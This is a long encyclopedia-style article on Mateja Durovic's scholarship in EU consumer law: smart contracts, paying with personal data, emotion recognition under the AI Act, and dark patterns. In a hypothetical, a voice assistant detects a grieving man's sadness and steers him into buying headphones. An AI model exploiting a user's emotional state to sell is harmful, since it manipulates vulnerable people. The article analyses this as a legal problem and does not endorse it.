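# Mateja Durovic on consumer protection and liability for AI products

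## Consumer law and smart contracts, 2014 to 2020

Mateja Durovic (Đurović in Serbian) is a scholar of consumer and contract law who has been a judge of the European Court of Human Rights since 16 September 2024. His academic writing is about how European law protects consumers, and how well that protection works when software makes sales and enforces contracts. He first wrote about the European Union's rules on unfair trading, then turned to blockchain contracts in 2018 and later to personal data, manipulative design and artificial intelligence.

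Durovic was born in Belgrade in 1984. He took his first law degree there and further degrees at Cambridge and at the European University Institute in Florence, where he completed his doctorate in 2014. His CV appears in *Election of judges to the European Court of Human Rights* (2024), published by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which elects the court's judges. The CV lists a year in the Legal Service of the European Commission, in a team whose subjects included consumer protection, and a role as principal academic adviser to the Commission's law reform project on "digital fairness". He taught at City University of Hong Kong from 2015 to 2017 and then at King's College London, where he became a full professor in 2023. King's College London's *Professor Mateja Durovic* adds consultancy for the United Nations and for BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations.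 PACE elected him to the court for nine years on 26 June 2024, but his articles are scholarship and do not carry the court's authority.

Apart from a monograph on unfair trading, most of Durovic's books are collections that he edited with others. They include *Consumer Protection in Asia*, with Geraint Howells, Hans-W. Micklitz and André Janssen; *Lawyering in the Digital Age* (2021), with F. De Elizalde, Janssen, L. Di Matteo and P. Ortolani; and *Private Law, Rule of Law and the European Court of Human Rights* (2024), with C. Poncibò. He also contributed to the part on smart contracts and disputes in *Autonomous Systems and the Law* (2019). Oxford Business Law Blog's *OBLB Book Release* lists that book's editors as Nikita Aggarwal, Horst Eidenmüller, Luca Enriques, Jennifer Payne and Kristin van Zwieten. His curriculum vitae also lists a 2024 book of his own on AI regulation and fundamental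 rights, with Oxford University Press.

### Unfair trading and contract law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) governs how traders in the EU may behave towards consumers before, during and after a sale. Smits (2016), in *New book*, a notice of Durovic's monograph, calls the directive's test of unfairness "a complicated three-step mechanism". An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time. If a practice is not on the list, a court asks whether it is misleading, through false statements or missing information, or aggressive, through harassment, coercion or undue influence, and whether it is likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A practice that does not meet this test is still unfair under a general clause if it falls short of professional diligence, meaning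 the care one may reasonably expect of an honest trader in that field, and is likely to distort consumers' economic behaviour materially.

Courts measure these effects on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice foreseeably distorts the behaviour of an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, courts instead measure its effect on the average member of that group.

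Contract law also protects the buyer. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 requires traders to supply certain information before the contract and gives most consumers who buy at a distance 14 days to withdraw. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term that the parties did not negotiate is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. Courts may not review whether a plainly stated price was a good one.

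Under Article 3(2), the UCPD is without prejudice to contract law. Durovic's doctoral thesis, *The impact of the unfair commercial practices directive (2005/29/EC) on contract law* (2014), argued that the directive had nonetheless changed the content of consumer contract law substantially. The published version, *European law on unfair commercial practices and contract law* (2016), examines that influence in relation to the average consumer, the duty to trade fairly, the duty of information and remedies.

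A 2012 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, *Pereničová and Perenič*, illustrates the indirect influence Durovic described. A Slovak lender had understated the annual cost of a loan. The court held that if such a misstatement is an unfair commercial practice, a judge may treat it as one factor in deciding whether the contract's terms are unfair, but it does not by itself make the contract void. Later legislation moved further in Durovic's direction. Since May 2022 the amended UCPD has required member states to give consumers individual remedies for unfair practices, including damages and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. The amendment also suggests that indirect influence had not helped consumers enough.

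A consumer brings a contract claim of this kind against the trader who made the contract, and can obtain repair, replacement, a refund or damages for breach. A product liability claim is brought against the producer, and the victim needs no contract with the producer. The victim must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and can recover for injury and damage to other property but not for the product's own loss in value. This liability is strict, meaning that the victim doesn't have to prove fault. EU law has imposed it since 1985, and a revised directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Durovic's work on smart contracts is almost entirely about contract law and unfair trading.

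### Whether code can make a contract

A smart contract is computer code, usually on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies), that carries out agreed steps automatically when set conditions are met. In *The Formation of Blockchain-based Smart Contracts in the Light of Contract Law* (2018), Durovic and Janssen ask whether such code seriously challenges the common law's account of how a contract is formed. They frame the alternatives as the end of contract formation as we know it and "much ado about nothing". In their handbook chapter, *Formation of Smart Contracts under Contract Law* (2019), they also ask which features of smart contracts remain difficult for contract law if it can in principle cope with their formation.

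English law had dealt with contracts made through machines long before smart contracts. A contract requires an offer, an acceptance, consideration (something given in exchange) and an intention to be legally bound. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971) Lord Denning treated the automatic machine at a car park as an offer, which the driver accepted by driving up to it. Code that releases a file to anyone who pays fits the same pattern. Intention is no harder to establish, because English courts judge it objectively, by how a reasonable person would understand the parties' conduct. The program does not need any intention of its own, because the people who publish the code and those who send it money supply it.

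Durovic's fullest statement is in a later paper, *A Legal Framework for Using Smart Contracts in Consumer Contracts* (Durovic and Willett, 2023). Durovic and Willett accept that code may act in place of one or both parties to a contract, but they consider it more common for two people to make an ordinary contract in ordinary language and use code only to perform it. Some smart contracts involve no legal contract at all, as when somebody uses code to manage their own digital assets.

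That division largely determines what happens when the code and the agreement differ. Where the agreement is in words and the code only performs it, the words prevail, so there is no right to a fee that the program deducts but the contract never mentions. Where the code contains the terms, a court has to interpret the code. Durovic and Willett, citing the 2018 article with Janssen, also insist that the information a trader has to give a consumer before the contract must be in natural language, because code cannot help an ordinary buyer to choose.

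Contracts formed by code can have harsh results between professional traders. Durovic and Willett cite *Quoine v B2C2*, which arose from a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange in 2017. Trading programs exchanged ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate, and the exchange reversed the trades the next day. In 2020 a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that reversing the trades breached the contract. The court considered what the programmer knew when deciding whether a mistake undid the trades, because the programs only did what the programmer had set them to do. A consumer who lost money on such a trade could at least have asked the court to test the standard terms for fairness.

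In *The Enforceability of Smart Contracts*, Durovic and Lech (2019) considered whether the law needed rewriting for smart contracts. They compared the continuing debate in the United Kingdom with the position in Italy, one of the first countries to recognise smart contracts as fully valid and enforceable. In 2021 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, found existing law flexible enough to accommodate them without a new statute, according to HSF Kramer's *Law Commission paper on smart legal contracts* (2021).

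### A car that locks itself

A smart contract can execute even if it is legally invalid. *Smart Contracting And The New Digital Directives* illustrates this with a vending machine, which hands over the goods even to a buyer acting under duress, although the sale is invalid. Because a court becomes involved only after the contract has executed, it has to put the parties back where they should have been rather than order performance. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart contracts* therefore predicts "restorative rather than enforcement remedies".

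Durovic and Willett also mention two technical ways to undo a transaction: a "fork", which starts a new branch of the blockchain, and a second smart contract that reverses the effect of the first. A fork needs the cooperation of much of the network, so it is impractical for a dispute over a consumer's late fee. The realistic remedy is a reversing transaction or an order to repay. The old entry stays on the ledger either way, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Arbitrating smart contract disputes* warns that the record may then no longer match the legal position.

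In a hypothetical case, a nurse hires a car for two years at £300 a month. Under the standard terms, if a payment is more than 24 hours late, the car locks and the company takes a £250 charge. A bank error delays one payment by two days. The code checks for the money, finds none, locks the car and deducts the charge.

A court would first ask whether it may review the term. The monthly £300 is the price, but a charge triggered by default probably is not, and the power to lock the car certainly is not. The court would then compare the term with the hirer's position without it, in which a payment two days late would hardly entitle the company to take the car away. It would also ask whether the company explained the term clearly and whether a hirer able to negotiate would have agreed to it. If the court finds the term unfair, the term never bound the nurse and the company must return the £250.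 By then she has been without a car for months, and the refund does not make up for the shifts she missed.

Delay of this sort is the centre of the argument in Durovic and Willett. Many consumer rights are "time sensitive", they say, and lose much of their worth if the holder can use them only at the end. Some of these rights are also simple. The 14-day right to cancel turns on a date, so code could remind the buyer and offer a button, which might even improve the poor take-up of that right. (Stolen passwords could then produce cancellations nobody wanted, and the two scholars ask for more work on this.)

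Rights over defective goods and unfair terms are harder to automate because they depend on standards such as "satisfactory quality" and "good faith", which require someone to balance many factors. Durovic and Willett consider giving each factor a score, say ten points for a safety problem and five for a minor defect. They reject this because too many of the factors lie outside the product, such as whether this buyer should have noticed the fault or whether fairer terms were on offer elsewhere.

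They propose that, for any long-term consumer contract, the law should allow only code that pauses when the consumer raises a dispute. Payment obligations and enforcement would also pause, as far as they depend on the disputed point. The parties or an alternative dispute resolution body would then decide the matter, and the code would restart, change or end accordingly. The nurse could press the button to pause the code and drive to work while the £250 was still in dispute.

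Part of this reasoning is outdated because it assumes code that follows "if, then" rules, whereas current language models can weigh open-ended factors and give reasons for a result. The better argument for the pause is now that the program belongs to one of the parties and that somebody still has to find out what happened at the bank.

### The claim that code replaces courts

Many supporters of smart contracts would say that the pause defeats their purpose. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) describes them as a way to secure performance without going to court, by "excising human discretion from contract execution", and treats this as a form of self-help that judges should not discourage. Bushansky still discusses replacing judicial enforcement with code in *Smart Contracts Barter and Contract Law Theory* (2026).

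In *How to Resolve Smart Contract Disputes* (2018), Durovic proposed "smart arbitration", which would settle disputes "without the need to leave the digital world", under a clause written into the code. But he saw EU consumer law as an obstacle. Citing the *Mostaza Claro* judgment of the EU Court of Justice, he wrote that a contract seemingly cannot make such arbitration the only way to resolve a dispute, whereas American law would permit it. The judgment requires a national court to annul an award that rests on an unfair arbitration clause, even if the consumer did not object during the arbitration. This is narrower than a ban, but a trader who relies on such a clause cannot count on keeping the dispute out of court.

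Five years later the emphasis had shifted. In their 2023 paper, Durovic and Willett argue that hard questions should be resolved off the blockchain. They borrow a contrast from the legal scholar Karen Yeung between "code as law", which lets the program govern, and the "code of law", which puts legal values first, and they favour the second. They observe that contracts generally exist to be enforced, but that the law has long made exceptions for consumers, such as the right to cancel. The reasons for those exceptions still apply when code is irreversible. They concede that pausing a program for human intervention requires more code and so leaves more room for bugs, but answer that lawmakers should define precisely when the intervention starts and stops.

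This is legally convincing, because a company cannot make an unfair term binding by automating it. The objection still has some force in practice, since most people will not sue over £250, and Durovic and Willett acknowledge "enormous practical problems" where traders are pseudonymous or abroad. They also say that nobody had yet reported the harms they describe, and that smart contracts might never become common in consumer trade.

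Until there are specific rules, Durovic and Willett would use the ban on aggressive practices, which brings Durovic back to the subject of his thesis. Under the ban, courts must consider any "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barrier" to a consumer's exercise of rights, and code that cannot pause might be one. Durovic and Willett themselves question whether a barrier is coercive if the trader does nothing more, whether it is "non-contractual" when it is part of the code that performs the contract, and what decision the consumer has taken. On the last question, they reply that a consumer who meets the barrier usually gives up, and that giving up is a decision. The UCPD's definition supports this, since it covers a decision not to exercise a contractual right. Their answer on coercion is weaker, and they claim only that it is arguable.

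They would prefer rules written for smart contracts. So would Verstappen, who thinks legislators must take account of what is distinct about the technology (*Regulating Unfair Commercial Practices in a Smart Contract Context*). The EU adopted one such rule, for a narrow field, in the Data Act of 2023. It required smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to include a means of stopping them, and made the software vendor responsible for this. The Commission proposed deleting the rule in November 2025.

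The remaining gap is the liability of whoever designed the code. The nurse has a contract only with the hire company, not with the firm that programmed the lock. Durovic and Willett point out that British unfair trading law gives consumers a private claim only against the trader they contract with or pay, and that negligence law does not cover purely financial loss of this kind. If the hire company is insolvent, she has nobody to claim from. They therefore propose a right to damages against designers whose code cannot pause. Product liability law would not help her either, because a locked car and a wrongful charge are neither injury nor damage to other property. She would have a product liability claim only if the lock engaged on a motorway and caused a crash.

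## Personal data and emotion recognition, 2021

By 2021 Durovic had moved from contracts that software performs to contracts in which consumers provide personal data instead of money. He wrote *A Consumer Law Perspective on the Commercialization of Data* (2021) with Franciszek Lech, his co-author on the enforceability of smart contracts. The paper begins with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited the Facebook data of up to 87 million people. Durovic and Lech point out that the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, imposed the $5 billion penalty on Facebook.

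### Paying with consent

Two EU directives of 2019 describe a consumer who "provides personal data" in return for a digital service. Durovic and Lech think this misdescribes the exchange, in which the consumer gives permission to collect extra data. A music app may already use some of a subscriber's data to run the account or meet legal duties. In exchange for the music, the subscriber lets the app's owner collect more, for example to build a profile for advertisers. The Digital Content Directive, which gives consumers remedies when digital content or services are defective, fits their reading because it does not cover a free service if the trader uses the data only to supply the service or comply with the law.

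If a consumer consents to the use of personal data in exchange for a service, the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The consumer may also withdraw it at any time. A trader who cannot rely on the consent has not lawfully received anything for the service, and Durovic and Lech fear that such traders would stop offering it. They also suggest that withdrawing consent might count as withdrawing from the contract, a question the Digital Content Directive leaves to national law.

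Consumers also cannot know how much the data they give up is worth. A company sells data as part of a large database or a customer profile, at a price that depends little on any one person in it. Durovic and Lech want consumer law to start examining the value exchanged, which courts do not assess when they review standard terms. This is the least developed part of their argument. They say that the value may be impossible to calculate, so it is hard to see what a court would measure. They also write of consumers' "proprietary interest" in their data, whereas the preamble to the Digital Content Directive says that personal data cannot be considered a commodity.

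They mainly criticize the reliance on consent. EU consumer law and data protection law both assume that people will choose sensibly if they are informed and free from pressure. Durovic and Lech give several reasons to doubt this. Companies merge data collected for one purpose with other data and use the result for another purpose, which the original consent did not cover. Sensors collect data without a screen on which to ask permission. People who need insurance or credit may be unable to refuse. And people who call themselves very concerned about privacy give away private information for small rewards, as Susan Athey and colleagues found in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

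A more damaging reason they give is that algorithms judge one person by patterns in the behaviour of others, a problem that better information would not solve. If a woman lets a company analyse her shopping, a lender may use the results to refuse a loan to a stranger who had no say in her decision.

Durovic and Lech still keep consent as the organising concept. They find it hard to think of a better one, since so much EU law depends on it. They would rather make consumers more aware and have regulators watch the areas where awareness is impossible. Their argument supports something stronger, because the stranger is still refused the loan however well the woman understands the lender's model.

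### Discrimination by proxy

Durovic and Lech are concerned with algorithms that discriminate unlawfully between customers by disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Few companies would program this deliberately, but a seemingly neutral fact can act as a proxy for the characteristic. A credit model that gives lower scores to people in a certain postcode may in effect penalise the ethnic minority that lives there. In 2018 Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that had learned from a mostly male workforce and penalised CVs containing the word "women's".

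The GDPR restricts the processing of data that reveal racial origin, religion or political opinions, and gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. Durovic and Lech object that consent can lift both protections, and that the first also does not apply to data a person has "manifestly made public". On their reading, an insurer could lawfully take names and interests from social media profiles, link them to race and charge more.

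That overstates the gap. EU equality directives already ban indirect discrimination in the supply of goods and services, on grounds of race since 2000 and of sex since 2004. In a 2023 case about Meta, Facebook's owner, the EU Court of Justice also read the exception for public data narrowly, requiring that users have clearly chosen to open the information to everyone. Durovic and Lech are right that discrimination of this kind is hard to prove, because a customer sees only her own price and not the model behind it. EU law also has no equivalent directive for religion, age or sexual orientation outside employment.

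### The New Deal for Consumers

In 2018 the European Commission proposed a package of reforms called the "New Deal for Consumers". Durovic and Lech use the name for three directives of 2019: the Digital Content Directive, a directive on the sale of goods, and Directive 2019/2161 on modernisation and enforcement. They consider the package a step in the right direction, mainly because it clearly extends consumer law to services that people receive in exchange for their data. Previously, lawyers had to argue that data were a kind of price, which could hurt consumers by exempting the exchange from review for fairness. The package also raised the maximum fine to 4% of annual turnover.

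Durovic and Lech complain that the package still relies on informed individuals. A trader must now tell buyers if it has used automated decision-making to personalise a price. They argue that this treats personalised pricing as acceptable so long as the trader mentions it. Consumers also gained a right to retrieve non-personal content that they created, in addition to the GDPR's right to move personal data to another company. The two rights depend on a distinction between personal and non-personal data that keeps changing as analysis improves. The GDPR right covers the data people provide, including their search history, but not what the company infers from it.

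They also criticise the package for not specifying which law prevails when consumer law and the GDPR conflict. The criticism is fair for Directive 2019/2161, but the Digital Content Directive states that data protection law prevails.

Durovic and Lech's remedy is to combine consumer, data protection and competition law. Take a free voice assistant whose terms let the company share recordings with advertisers. A data protection authority would ask whether users had freely consented. A court applying consumer law would ask whether the term was unfair, and could treat a breach of the GDPR as evidence that it was. An unfair term would not bind the user, which matters because the GDPR has few rules on what happens to a contract after a breach. A competition authority would ask whether a dominant company was abusing its position. The 2023 *Meta* judgment supports part of this approach by allowing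 a competition authority to find a breach of the GDPR if it cooperates with the data protection authorities. Durovic and Lech say little about who would take the lead.

### Emotions as data

The company behind the voice assistant may also want to know how its users feel. Durovic examined that possibility with Jonathon Watson, then a researcher at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, in *Nothing to Be Happy about* (2021). The paper describes call centres that pass angry callers to human staff, cars that respond to tired or aggressive drivers, and a device that releases a calming scent. Such systems draw on faces, voices, gait, heart rate or how hard someone presses a screen. Durovic and Watson acknowledge serious doubts about accuracy, especially for facial expressions, but think lawmakers should plan for the technology to improve.

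In 2017 the Commission had described emotions as "highly sensitive information", alongside medical conditions and political views, in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy that it later abandoned. But emotions are not among the "special categories" of data whose use Article 9 of the GDPR restricts, usually by requiring explicit consent. Biometric data are included only when a company uses them to identify somebody uniquely. Article 9 therefore covers software that analyses a voice to recognise its owner, but may not cover software that analyses it to detect sadness.

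One way round this is to treat emotions as health data, since older guidance counted "emotional capacity" as health information. Durovic and Watson worry that this stretches the category too far and would prefer to add emotions to the list. The health argument has since become stronger for lasting conditions, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a protected characteristic indirectly. Months of recordings that point to depression could well qualify, though a recording of one bad evening probably would not.

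Data about an emotion that falls outside Article 9 is still personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. The company needs a lawful basis for using it, and the person can object to its use in direct marketing.

### The 2021 proposal and the final AI Act

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban some uses of AI, impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones and require only a notice for certain others. The proposal defined an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Durovic and Watson object that other data can reveal emotions too, and that the rules would not apply if no one could identify the person from the data. A company could avoid even the duty to notify by using a different kind of data.

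They had several objections to the proposed bans. The ban on subliminal manipulation covered systems used "in order to" distort behaviour, which implies intent, but a toy might harm a child's emotional development without anyone intending it. The harm had to be physical or psychological, so financial loss did not count. A second ban protected people who were vulnerable because of age or disability. The UCPD also mentions credulity, but neither law mentioned temporary states such as grief. The ban on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personality, applied only to public authorities.

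Emotion recognition counted as high-risk when police or border authorities used it, but mostly not when companies used it on customers. Those customers would learn only that a system was operating, not whether it was analysing their voice, gaze or walk.

Durovic and Watson think existing consumer law could fill some of these gaps. The UCPD covers economic harm. The Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to disclose a product's main characteristics and functionality before a sale, and these could include emotion recognition based on any kind of data. If a software update adds the feature later, the Digital Content Directive requires clear notice of the change. But they doubt that more disclosure is enough, because traders already have to supply so much information that the important details get lost, and an effort at transparency ends in "opacity".

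The final Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), answers most of their criticisms at least in part.

| Criticism of the 2021 proposal | Final AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The definition depends on biometric data that identify a person | Article 3(39) keeps biometric data, but these no longer have to identify anyone uniquely | Partly met |
| The manipulation ban requires intent | Article 5(1)(a) covers the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour | Met |
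| The bans ignore economic harm | Recital 29 includes harm to financial interests, but the harm must be significant | Partly met |
| The list of vulnerabilities is too narrow | Article 5(1)(b) adds a "specific social or economic situation", but not credulity or mood | Partly met |
| The social scoring ban covers only public authorities | Article 5(1)(c) also covers companies | Met |
| Most consumer uses are not high-risk | Annex III, point 1(c), lists emotion recognition generally; Article 5(1)(f) bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Met, but delayed |
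| The notice says too little | Article 50(3) still requires notice only that the system is operating | Not met |

Article 5(1)(a) still refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which a company might read as requiring intent. But Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the ban can apply even if nobody intended significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban can apply without an intention to manipulate, although the threshold is high.

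The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* followed in February 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the bans. Under the guidelines, Article 5(1)(f) bars a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger but does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger, one of the uses that Durovic and Watson describe. The Commission also says that software uses biometric data if it infers emotions from how a person types, but not if it infers them from what the person writes.

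The bans in the table have applied since 2 February 2025. The duty to notify people of emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026, and the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the European Union's 2026 reform, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, did not postpone it. The reform did postpone the high-risk rules, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and the other uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

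One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by then. The delay will also have effects after 2027, because the high-risk rules will not apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the new date until the system's design changes significantly. The reform also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

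### Selling to a sad customer

Durovic and Watson mention "retail therapy" in a single clause, as an example of software that detects sadness and encourages a person to shop, but do not apply the law to it in detail. Suppose a man comes home from his father's funeral and asks his voice assistant for quiet music. The assistant infers from the pitch and pace of his voice that he is sad, suggests that he treat himself, and offers him headphones for €180, which he agrees to buy.

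The recording and the inference are personal data under the GDPR because the company links them to his account. The company needs a lawful basis to use them, but probably not the explicit consent that health data would usually require. He can order the company to stop using them for marketing if he knows it is doing so.

The UCPD gives him a better argument. In deciding whether a practice is aggressive, courts consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". A father's death is grave enough, unlike a bad day at work. The company could reply that only its software detected his sadness, but that is a weak answer because it built the feature to find sad people and sell to them. He would still have to show that the company put undue pressure on him. If he succeeds, he may claim damages. It would be simpler to use the 14-day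 right to cancel, which he has because he bought the headphones at a distance.

Information duties help him less because, even if the seller had to tell him that the assistant detects emotions, he could have read that two years before the funeral.

The bans in the 2021 proposal would almost certainly not have covered this case, because he heard the offer, so it was hardly subliminal, he lost only money, and grief is neither an age nor a disability. The final Act can cover financial loss and manipulation that is not subliminal, but €180 is unlikely to be "significant harm", though a long run of such offers that left him in debt might be. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would still fit poorly, because bereavement is not obviously a "social or economic situation". The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not apply in his home. However, the company that runs the assistant must tell him that it uses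 emotion recognition, and from December 2027 the high-risk rules will cover new systems of this kind.

Suppose instead that the assistant ignores his voice and relies on a typed message, "I buried my father today." A current language model can easily infer grief from that. Because the words are not biometric data, the company has no duty under Article 50(3) to tell him about the inference, and point 1(c) of Annex III does not make the system high-risk. The UCPD applies in both cases, because whether a practice is aggressive does not depend on whether the trader learned of the death from his voice or from his words.

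## Manipulative design and platform rules, 2022 to 2024

Companies usually design the screens on which consumers consent to the use of their data. In *How to Protect Consumers in the Digital Era*, Durovic (2024) argues that the design often determines whether consumers consent. He concludes that everyone who uses an interface with dark patterns should count as a vulnerable consumer.

Durovic writes about online choice architecture, the design of the screens and options through which people choose. This design can help them, as when a computer comes with antivirus software. A dark pattern is a design that deceives users or steers them into choices they would not otherwise make. Durovic takes much of his vocabulary from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a British regulator. The CMA looks at how a company structures choices (for example, by bundling products), presents information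 (for example, by adding charges late) and applies pressure (for example, by warning that stock is low).

Durovic gives three reasons for treating all these users as vulnerable. Defaults undermine their consent. They cannot follow how companies collect their data. They also do not realize that they give up data in exchange for a "free" service, so they do not compare services by how much data each one takes.

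### Fertility apps

Durovic's examples come from a 2023 study of popular fertility apps in Australia by the legal scholar Katharine Kemp. One app, Ovia, asks users whether it may use their data for advertising. Bold text beside the "Next" button gives the impression that advertisers will not receive personal health information, but according to the sentence before it, they may receive health data. Users are also told that if they decline, they may still get generic ads that they find "less relevant", which makes agreeing sound like the sensible option.

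Flo shares data with AppsFlyer, a marketing analytics company whose own partners include Pinterest, Google Ads and Facebook. My Calendar promises never to sell its users' data, but its privacy policy allows the data to go to a buyer if the business is sold. A third of the apps in Kemp's study made similar promises and kept a similar right in the fine print.

These examples support Durovic's second reason well, since even a careful reader of Flo's policy could not find out where her data ended up. They support the third less well, because "gold" members of Pregnancy+, a subscription app, know that they are paying and also give up data. Google can use their advertising ID to personalise its own ads.

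The examples are also Australian. In the EU, the GDPR requires explicit consent for most uses of health data, and the EU Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. A screen like Ovia's might well already be unlawful in the EU. If so, the problem is partly enforcement.

### The evidence on defaults

To show how strong defaults are, Durovic cites a 2003 study of organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. He writes that about 90% of people are donors where they must opt out and only 10% where they must opt in. The study actually compared consent rates, which ranged from about 4% to 28% in four European countries with opt-in systems and from about 86% to nearly 100% in seven with opt-out systems. Donations themselves differed much less. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out system raised them by about 16%.

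Durovic also reports that people are 27% more likely to select one of two options if it is the default. His source, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, found a considerable average effect across 58 studies. But several of the studies found no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option. On attention, Durovic reports that people leave a quarter of web pages within four seconds. That finding comes from 25 people's browsing in the mid-2000s, though he cites a later paper for it.

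None of this overturns the claim that defaults matter. A bigger difficulty is that Durovic uses the word "default" in two senses. Sometimes it means an option that the company has selected in advance, which is what these studies tested. Elsewhere it means terms that the user must accept without negotiation to get the service. Users can end up "agreeing" in both cases, but better screen design would help only those who overlook a ticked box, not those who read the terms, dislike them and have no alternative.

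### Dark patterns under the UCPD

The UCPD does not mention dark patterns, but Durovic thinks it covers most of them. A practice can be misleading through its "overall presentation" even if every statement is correct. This matters because many dark patterns manipulate users without stating anything that could be false, for example by making the "accept" button bright and the "refuse" button grey.

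He does not apply this test to the apps, but it fits Ovia's screen. A court would look at the whole screen, including the bold text and its position, and ask whether it was likely to deceive the average user into a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The company could not defend itself just by pointing to the accurate sentence above.

The ban on aggressive practices is harder to apply where the trader must have knowingly exploited a consumer's misfortune or circumstances. Following BEUC, Durovic suggests that A/B testing can show awareness. A company that tests two versions of a screen on different users, and keeps the one that more people accept, knows how its design affects users. He concedes that this could be difficult to prove. The company holds the test records, and the UCPD's special rule on evidence lets courts make traders substantiate only their factual claims, not design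 choices such as the colour of a button.

The need to prove awareness is a narrower problem than Durovic suggests, because awareness is part of only one of the five factors that courts weigh, and a practice can be misleading without it. The problem matters most in personalised marketing. The grieving man who bought the headphones would have to prove that the company knew of his distress, though an advertising system might have inferred it and stored it only as a score.

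### If every user is vulnerable

BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. Durovic's category would therefore include almost everyone who goes online.

Durovic's proposal to treat all users as vulnerable would change less than it seems. Courts already judge a practice that affects a vulnerable group by the standard of the group's average member, who here would be the average user. The proposal would therefore amount to expecting less of the ordinary consumer, which lawmakers could do directly by redefining the average consumer. All users are also hardly the clearly identifiable group that the existing provision requires, a condition that Ondrejová emphasises in *Definition of a particularly vulnerable consumer*.

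The proposal is also somewhat circular. A court would have to find a dark pattern before it could treat the users as vulnerable, and to do that it would have to decide whether the design steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. By then it would have answered most of the question that the vulnerability test was supposed to help with. If the law bans a particular pattern outright, nobody has to prove vulnerability.

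Durovic's broad view of vulnerability disadvantages people who need more help than others. Goanta (2026), in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, notes that the category has traditionally helped lawmakers and courts identify those most in need of protection. On Durovic's view, a woman using a fertility app after a miscarriage and a man booking a hotel room would both be vulnerable. A court could still recognise a narrower group within the larger one, but Durovic does not say how.

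Still, a rule that protects every user would avoid a privacy problem that he does not mention. A company that must treat vulnerable people differently has to find out who they are, and so may collect more data about them. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), from the data policy think tank CIPL, raises loss of privacy as an objection to special rules for vulnerable groups.

Durovic was not alone in this, as Natali Helberger and colleagues had already proposed a presumption that all consumers are vulnerable online in a 2021 report for BEUC, according to the blog Transformative Private Law. The report uses the term "digital asymmetry", which locates the problem in the relationship between trader and consumer rather than in the consumer. In a chapter of *The New Shapes of Digital Vulnerability in European Private Law* (Crea and De Franceschi, 2024), Federica Casarosa and Hans-W. Micklitz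 distinguish three forms of this asymmetry: the consumer cannot deal with the trader on equal terms, the trader designs the environment, and the trader knows far more about the consumer than the consumer knows about the trader.

Durovic's reasons fit digital asymmetry better than vulnerability, because defaults depend on who designs the environment and hidden data collection depends on who knows what. Asymmetry also suggests a practical remedy, since the party with the records can reasonably bear the burden of proof. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC asks lawmakers to make businesses prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. That would address the difficulty Durovic identified with A/B testing. He asks the Commission for guidance that incorporates digital asymmetry, but does not discuss moving the burden of proof.

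He came closer to BEUC's position in a chapter he wrote with Eleni Kaprou for the same collection. They use the term digital asymmetry for both the imbalance online and the "embedded vulnerability of consumers", and call for "more holistic and extensive reform" of the UCPD. One heading refers to the "façade of the average consumer".

In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and TikTok, sees no need to fundamentally revise the average-consumer standard. The Court of Justice provided a better argument for keeping it in *Compass Banca* (November 2024), which held that even a reasonably well-informed and observant consumer may decide under the influence of cognitive biases. Courts can therefore take account of much of the behaviour that worries Durovic without treating every consumer as vulnerable.

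### Remedies that depend on the screen

Durovic considers two remedies from the CMA. The first would require companies to set defaults in the consumer's interest. He doubts that this would work, because consumers want different things and an authority would struggle to check whether a company had chosen the default for the consumer's benefit or its own. This objection is good for insurance or phone contracts but weaker for privacy, where the law can require sharing to be off until the user turns it on. The GDPR already requires companies to limit processing by default to the data they need for each purpose.

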